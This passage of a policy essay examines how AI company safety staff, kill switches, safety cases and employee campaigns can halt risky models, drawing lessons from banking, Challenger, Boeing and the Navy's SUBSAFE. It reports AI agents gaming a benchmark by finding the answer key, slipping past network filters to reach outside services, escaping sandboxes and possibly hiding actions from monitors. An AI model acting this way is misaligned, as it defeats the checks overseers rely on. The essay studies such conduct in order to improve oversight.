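The most useful evidence is the contrast with GPT-6 Astra, a troubling model that OpenAI released within a month of withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had a worse score than a model already on sale, so the safety staff had a clear comparison to show and the company lost little by agreeing with them. Public pressure had also grown, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of the scores. Several people at OpenAI would probably have opposed the release for different reasons, which makes p, the chance that the outcome depended on Jain, fairly small. The people who built the tests for deception and scope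 may deserve more credit, because without those tests OpenAI might have seen only a model that worked harder than the last one.

### Whether a company should be deciding at all

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He doubts OpenAI in particular because it repeatedly failed to contain its models and took weeks to tell Australian officials about the break-in there. He also objects to any lab making such decisions, because a company makes more money if it has the best model on the market, and companies that are behind have an even stronger reason to ignore safety concerns and catch up. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

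This is a good argument against relying on Jain's successors, but a weaker one against giving them a veto in the meantime. No American regulator currently has the power Jackson describes, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A regulator would also need insiders, because it would probably start from the company's own tests and, if it examined only releases, would miss models kept for internal use. Still, government approval could hold every company to the same standard, which no safety lead can do, so that someone who blocks a model doesn't lose the market to a rival.

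### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also stopped models during training that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

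The attack was one trigger, and the other was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach that level, and from then on it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. The written threshold thus changed how OpenAI handled the model while it was still in development. OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delay to its research. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also said that the changes weren't solely a response to the attack and that it was rewriting the framework itself.

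One of the August rules gave stop authority to the people on duty. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had to decide for themselves whether a message board full of agents was a reason to stop.

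An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. In a search exercise, OpenAI had asked an agent in training to find a particular person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. The agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but that failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information, and searched a downloaded copy of the test for the answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes these steps, drawing on OpenAI's own report.

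The monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert had the highest priority, staff missed the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI had announced only a month earlier by roughly two hours.

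OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It resumed the rest on 1 October, by its count 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider pause may have been shorter, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to widen the pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it paused because of the gap in its network, but the timing suggests that publicity helped to turn one stopped run into a general pause.

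The pause improved security as well as calming critics. OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack the research environment, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. Any of them might have allowed another incident if training had continued without a pause.

### The rules that followed

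OpenAI's new approach is based on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the Astra decision, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

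If a lab requires a safety case, it can go ahead with a model only when it has good evidence that the model is safe, so a safety lead who wants to stop the model doesn't have to show that anything will go wrong. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI released a model although its safety testers couldn't determine whether it was safe. An inconclusive test should stop a model under this rule, but not under one that holds a model back only when a test finds a danger.

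Under the proposal, the managers who run the training would also be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would cover both. This might help safety leads more than an extra veto, since it gives the managers, who usually oppose them, a reason to agree. Zvi would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. He doubts the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks it is far better than what companies do now.

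Safety cases can be wrong, however. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so a manager with a veto who read it would probably have approved the run.

By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that each stage relies on different protections. During research the company can't yet count on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on isolation and trains its frontier models with no live internet access. The paper says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions and the board's Safety and Security Committee "may" oversee them, which leaves open whether either body sees every case.

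OpenAI also built a central off switch called Control Room. Every research job gets an identity number, and whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone revokes that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every request is refused if Control Room fails. Jobs involving AI agents must also be linked to an approved safety case.

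The design matters because a stop order now works even if the program it targets doesn't respond. The program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. September's two and a half hours were about 250 times as long, but at least part of that time was spent in confusion about whether to stop.

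Another of OpenAI's proposals would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This wouldn't have helped in September either, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. Some misbehaviour may also never raise an alert. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards.

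Control Room probably helps junior staff most. Stopping one job for an hour disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so a researcher who raises a false alarm loses little influence. A safety lead who asks the company to cancel a product has to be much surer that she is right.

### When the checks gave way

OpenAI had a written framework when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but the launch date took priority. The *Washington Post* reported that July that safety staff had felt pressed to squeeze the new tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It rated the model within the framework's limits, so it formally complied. But the threshold was of little use to testers who didn't have time to examine the model properly.

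In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, who then led this work, said that automation had let the company strike a good balance. That may be true of tests that a computer can run overnight, but it is less convincing for faults that appear only after people have used a model for weeks, like those OpenAI found in its long-running model the following year.

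Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but the company has since revised the policy repeatedly. In May 2025, days before releasing its first model that needed a higher level of security, it narrowed the range of attackers that this security had to withstand. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to train more powerful models only if it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

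Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors pushed ahead. A company may also be right to abandon a promise it can't keep. If a threshold is vague and crossing it would ruin the business, the staff who interpret the tests will be under great pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. An honest estimate of the risk might then be more useful than a strict rule that people bend.

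Critics replied that the company was removing its promise just as it was beginning to matter. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The change also weakens insiders by leaving them with something much closer to an advisory role. An Anthropic researcher could previously point to a sentence in the policy and ask whether the company had met its terms, but now she has to persuade her managers that their overall judgement of the risk is mistaken.

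In August 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, and it had been cautious in other ways, such as limiting its Claude Mythos model to approved organisations. But it had written the report and judged the safeguards itself.

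### What separates the cases

A rule written in advance is not enough, since OpenAI had one for GPT-4o and Anthropic changed its own. A rule protects an insider best when management can't change it before she can invoke it. The conditions that two state attorneys general placed on OpenAI in 2025 have this advantage over a policy the company can amend by itself.

Measurable results seem to matter more. GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse than its predecessor, and OpenAI held it back. When testers could say only that they didn't know whether a model was safe, OpenAI released it. This is discouraging for anyone worried about a model clever enough to behave well during tests, because its scores would be good or unclear.

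Public incidents came shortly before OpenAI's training pauses and the Astra decision, and no comparable incident preceded the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model because of failures staff had seen while using it, not a public incident, but that pause affected only a limited group of employees. Anthropic didn't pause in August, even though it had also found that its models had broken into real systems. An incident evidently makes a pause easier to propose but doesn't guarantee one. Its effect will also fade, so safety leads have limited time to turn alarm into rules and working controls such as Control Room.

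The chief executive's agreement is the hardest condition to assess, because OpenAI's training pauses and the Astra decision all seem to have had it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman described the August pause as keeping an earlier commitment to intervene when capabilities outran safety. In September he joined Dario Amodei and others in calling for slower development, and then defended the Astra decision on television. No safety lead at OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have stopped a model against the chief executive's wishes. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that safety leads can give a willing chief executive reasons and the means to stop, but almost no evidence of what they can do when the chief executive is unwilling.

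Altman's agreement may have depended on the other conditions. Overruling Jain would have meant launching a model that had failed its tests, in the same week that a state asked a court to halt the company's training. If he had wanted to launch it anyway, her best remaining option would probably have been to take the test results to the board's Safety and Security Committee before the launch.

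## What safety officers in other industries have achieved

AI companies offer few cases of safety staff trying to stop something their bosses wanted. For decades, older industries have employed people to prevent rare disasters, and researchers and official inquiries have studied their successes and failures in detail.

### Risk managers in American banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety lead's. The risk officer is supposed to restrain traders and executives, who earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally cause huge losses. But banks may appoint risk officers just to satisfy regulators and leave the power with the traders.

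Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether risk officers make a difference. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2013. It covers 72 listed bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the authors recorded six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
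- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined the six facts into one index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from the data, so they didn't have to judge which fact mattered most. They measured extreme losses by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

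Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. For example, a bank whose shares would otherwise have lost 10% on its worst days would have lost about 8.9%. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and earned more on their assets.

Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire strong risk managers, in which case the managers would deserve no credit for the lower risk. Some evidence supports this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls than others in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

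To try to rule out this explanation, Ellul and Yerramilli first compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture. Tail risk was still lower after a bank's score rose. But a bank might become more cautious and strengthen its controls at the same time, so they also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, which the bank itself didn't decide. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, though they think those changes explain part of it. The second method could still mislead if banks of similar size had something else in common, such as closer attention from regulators.

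The study separated the effects of the risk officer's power and the board's oversight, and found that the safer banks' lower tail risk in the crisis came mainly from the quality of the board's oversight. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one didn't distinguish the safer banks from the others. An AI company's safety lead may similarly achieve little unless some directors understand her warnings and meet often enough to hear them.

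### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site could fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Rubber hardens in the cold, so the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly to stop burning gas from escaping.

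The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the telephone call that evening in which the engineers presented their evidence to NASA. Hot gas had leaked past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

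Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

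Lund later said he changed his mind because Thiokol felt that night that it had to prove its rockets weren't ready to fly, when normally it had to convince NASA that they were. The engineers couldn't prove it, because Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the seals would perform in the cold, and gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Under the usual rule, their uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch.

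The warning also never reached the people who made the final decision. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss how bad weather might affect the recovery of the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his own office had settled the matter. The launch director later testified that he would have refused to launch if he had known. That is easy to say in hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead in that case.

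The people who objected to launching Challenger the night before the accident were engineers and managers on the booster project, not safety officers. The Rogers Commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

### How small departures became normal

NASA had known for years that the joint was dangerous. In 1982 it listed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged the joint's second O-ring on one flight, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor the launch director knew about the constraint or the waivers. Classifying the damage as an anomaly would have required a formal review, but his office didn't do so. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the fault, then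 failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, she argued that each time a flight returned with damaged seals, engineers and managers found a reason to consider the damage acceptable. They then came to expect that much damage, so slightly worse damage on a later flight seemed only a small change. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly endangering the crew.

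The commission placed more blame on individuals. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, it found that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials. If the commission is right, more honest managers might have prevented the disaster. But if Vaughan is right, honest managers could have made the same mistake, and somebody outside the group needed to compare the latest flight with the original standard.

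AI companies could drift in the same way. GPT-6.1 Astra looked bad compared with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra was already worrying. If each new model only has to match the last one, standards can fall a little with every release.

### Pressure on Boeing's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing engineers check designs on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" have a formal duty to the FAA and know far more about the aircraft than most outsiders could, but they still work for the company whose designs they check.

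Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, from September 2020, describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016, at the height of work to certify the aircraft. Of the authorized representatives who replied, 39% felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

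Boeing's engineers had noticed the flaw. In 2015 one authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another concern was raised the next year, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, dismissed it. Four authorized representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and that he had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

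Managers had strong reasons to stay on schedule. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and senior staff on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, suggested halting production because of safety problems. He testified that the general manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

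The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained the aircraft's certification followed the rules. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA also sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, both after the crashes.

Pressure doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016. He told the committee he hadn't known that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how slowly the test pilot had responded. If nobody had told him about these dangers, he couldn't have weighed them against the schedule.

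### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after USS Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them, as many as they could without delaying the vessel. About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

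*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) explained the programme's rules to Congress. Three separate groups share responsibility for each submarine. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. Specialists in the technical authority set the engineering standards, and only they can approve an exception. A safety office audits everyone's work, including work at Navy headquarters.

Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, the programme manager must present evidence that it meets the requirements. The technical authority and the safety office must both agree, and either can stop the process over a problem until it is resolved. A fourth official must then discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions before deciding whether to certify the submarine. The Navy requires a signed record of every relevant piece of work, and a submarine without those records can't be certified, however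 well the shipyard did the job. After the trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted use.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in October 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion didn't have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy had never lost a submarine that did.

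SUBSAFE can't account for the whole improvement, because the earlier period includes much more primitive submarines. The programme changed designs, materials and shipyard practices as well as giving safety staff more power. Sullivan was describing a programme he helped run, but he was frank about its failures. Reviews in the 1980s found that years of success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and the office's audits helped to expose this drift, which the programme was designed to prevent.

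In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the official inquiry cited SUBSAFE as a model. Shuttle managers still controlled the schedule and budget and also decided on exceptions to safety requirements, much as Mulloy had in 1985. The inquiry recommended giving those decisions to an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), a joint team had begun studying the Navy's methods, including SUBSAFE, in August 2002, but NASA had not yet given anyone powers like SUBSAFE's when it lost Columbia.

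### Protections that AI companies could copy

The Navy's rules and the failures at NASA and Boeing suggest three protections for safety staff. The first is a separate reporting line. At NASA, Mulloy could waive his own constraint because he was responsible for both the boosters' safety and their readiness to fly. Boeing's representatives had authority from the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to NASA's and Boeing's than to the Navy's, since its safety teams report to a vice president who also runs research.

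Who bears the burden of proof may matter even more. Before a rare disaster, the evidence is nearly always inconclusive, so whoever has to prove their case will usually lose. SUBSAFE puts the burden on the people who want the submarine to sail, and the safety cases that OpenAI has proposed would do the same for training runs. But such a rule also delays many projects that would have gone well.

Staff also need protection when they disagree, and an invitation to speak isn't enough. NASA asked whether anybody objected to the Challenger launch, but only after managers at its contractor, Thiokol, had overruled their engineers, who would have had to object in front of their customer. The Navy's certifying official has to look for dissent and deal with it before signing. It is easier for a junior engineer to disagree when an official seeks out her view than to interrupt a conference call and contradict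 her own vice president.

These protections probably work best together. An independent safety officer who has to prove that a disaster will happen can still lose the argument, and a strict burden of proof does little if the programme manager can waive it. But no study has tested the combination. Inquiries examine disasters, so they rarely describe the times when a similar warning was wrong or when an ordinary manager listened to one, and Congress heard about SUBSAFE because it had succeeded. The bank study is the only evidence here that compares organisations with stronger and weaker safeguards across a whole industry, and it found a much smaller benefit than the Navy's record suggests.

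### Where the comparison is weak

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme covers only flooding and recovery from flooding, and leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes. Its engineers can list the parts that keep water out and test each one. Nobody can yet write such a list for loss of control of AI, because researchers don't know which properties of a model would cause it. An AI lab that kept a signed record of every test could confirm that staff had followed the procedure, but not that they had tested for the right things.

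Unlike a submarine, an AI model might also behave differently when somebody inspects it, so a safety officer at an AI company can trust a good result less than a naval engineer can trust a weld that passed inspection.

In all these industries, somebody outside the company also had power over it. Banks had supervisors, Boeing needed the FAA's approval, and Thiokol depended on NASA. The outsiders didn't always help: NASA pushed Thiokol towards the launch, and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. But a regulator can at least hold competitors to the same standard. The Navy also has an advantage because it uses the submarines itself and loses no customers if one is late. An AI company that copied SUBSAFE's rules would still have to compete with companies that hadn't. Even within government, a speaker from the Navy's nuclear reactor programme warned, in a transcript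 published by the Department of Energy, that its lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

Finally, older industries learned from repeated accidents, which society survived. The Navy had lost 16 submarines by the time it created SUBSAFE, and it still trains staff by playing them a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. AI companies have had only smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. They would have to base their strictest rules on these incidents, because a catastrophic loss of control might leave nobody able to write the rules afterwards.

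## What employees can win by acting together

Thiokol's managers could overrule two engineers on the night before the Challenger launch because doing so had no immediate consequences for them. AI companies have more to lose by ignoring their researchers, particularly when many object at once.

### Where staff get their power

Few people know how to train a frontier model. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that in 2025 companies competed for the best of them with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Replacing them is slow because newcomers have to learn systems that their predecessors helped build. A researcher who quits OpenAI can expect an offer from a rival, so a threat to leave is believable. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

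The number of employees who act together also matters. Colleagues can cover for one researcher who leaves, but if a whole team leaves together, nobody remains to explain its work. Each person still has a reason to wait for others to act first, since anyone who objects alone risks their job for little gain. Open letters and group chats help by showing people how many others would join them.

A company deciding whether to give in can compare two costs. Let q be the chance that staff carry out a threat, L what the company loses if they do, and C the cost of doing what they ask. Giving in pays when:

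q × L > C

Suppose twenty researchers, each worth $100 million to the company, object to something, and there is a 5% chance that they would all leave over it. The company's expected loss is $100 million, so it should give up anything worth less than that to keep them. It would agree to drop an embarrassing policy, but not to delay a flagship model at a cost of $1 billion. Staff should therefore win cheap requests fairly often and expensive ones rarely.

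This kind of collective voice is stronger than one person's objection, but it gives staff no legal rights over the company's decisions. A union can win some of these rights by negotiating an enforceable contract. American law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to make. Managers don't have the same right to bargain. A union at OpenAI could demand job protection for people who raise safety concerns, but it couldn't force the company to negotiate over releasing a model. AI staff relied on collective voice in the 2026 campaigns, so the companies can take back most of their concessions.

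### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff won a victory in 2018 that didn't last. The company was supplying technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles ruling out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

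Bad publicity may have contributed to Google's decision to give in, which cost it little because the contract was small by its standards. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The ban had lasted less than seven years. Like the safety frameworks, it was the company's own policy, so Google could change it once the pressure had gone.

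### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen such limits. Just over 200 people had signed by the evening of 26 February, and the total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

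The victory over Maven had been limited because the Pentagon could go to another supplier. The letter's signatories tried to address that problem. If Google and OpenAI had held to the same limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had few good alternatives. But the signatories were a tiny share of the workforce, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people.

It is unclear whether the letter influenced either company. At Anthropic, Curi reports, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic had taken its position before its rivals' staff wrote their letter. Anthropic's researchers probably made it harder for its leaders to retreat, which is easier than persuading leaders to take a new position.

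### OpenAI's change of mind on regulation

80,000 Hours credited OpenAI's employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. The dates support at least part of that claim.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Outsiders were furious, and one legal expert called it a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI's staff also objected, and took their complaints to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, at a tense meeting in May. In mid-May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it didn't support the liability shield and had never meant to endorse it. It also backed SB 315, a much stronger bill. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*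 reports that the change came in the weeks after employees expressed their disappointment.

Curi describes the new Illinois bill as a transparency bill. It also requires large frontier developers to pay for independent audits every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law originally included audits too, but industry opposition got them removed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the audits in Illinois.

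OpenAI's support in California came much later in the process. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was endorsing four bills, including SB 813, which concerns independent assessments of AI risk. The legislature had already passed all four, so only the governor could still stop them. According to the California State Senate, he signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme.

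Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Lehane similarly wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. But people close to the companies told Curi that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and want to shape it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to its existing AI safety law, and quoted an expert who suggested that safety was only part of the motive.

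Staff probably deserve more credit for Illinois than for California. OpenAI changed course in Illinois two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain the change, although the public outrage in April might. By September, the attack, lawmakers' reaction to it and the new models had given OpenAI other reasons to support regulation, and it gave up little by supporting bills that had already passed. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The complaint is useful evidence because the source disliked the researchers' influence, though a frustrated negotiator may also exaggerate it.

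### Greg Brockman's donation

Staff also objected to personal donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had pledged another $25 million for 2026. In February he defended the gifts and acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed, saying the company had never had universal consensus, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

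The group also came up at the May meeting with Lehane. On 1 June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the Brockmans' support was personal, that OpenAI didn't direct the group, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. Their donations came to less than a hundredth of Brockman's first gift, but they publicly embarrassed the company.

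In late September Brockman told staff that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". He wrote that the group kept reflecting on the company and had "become so much of a distraction for people here" (*New York Times*, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*). In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the employees with his decision.

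Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives who had worked to make the group's money politically damaging to accept. Pressure from progressives and from staff may both have contributed, and the staff's anger may have come partly from the bad press. But Brockman mentioned the effect on colleagues in his own message, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of employees changing a senior executive's decision.

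The concession was also small, since OpenAI lost no money and Brockman could still give later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and was spending on at least 48 congressional races in October. Losing Brockman's second gift may have weakened the group slightly, but any effect on the risk of losing control of AI is too indirect to estimate.

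### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" is the industry's word for capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or halting the growth of AI capability.

The statement says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. It says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to pace "the frontier of automated AI development".

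They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A first-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The table shows the four companies with the most signatories. The shares are rounded from Andrew Trask's count, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn and is quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

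| Company | Signatories | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | Supported the statement |
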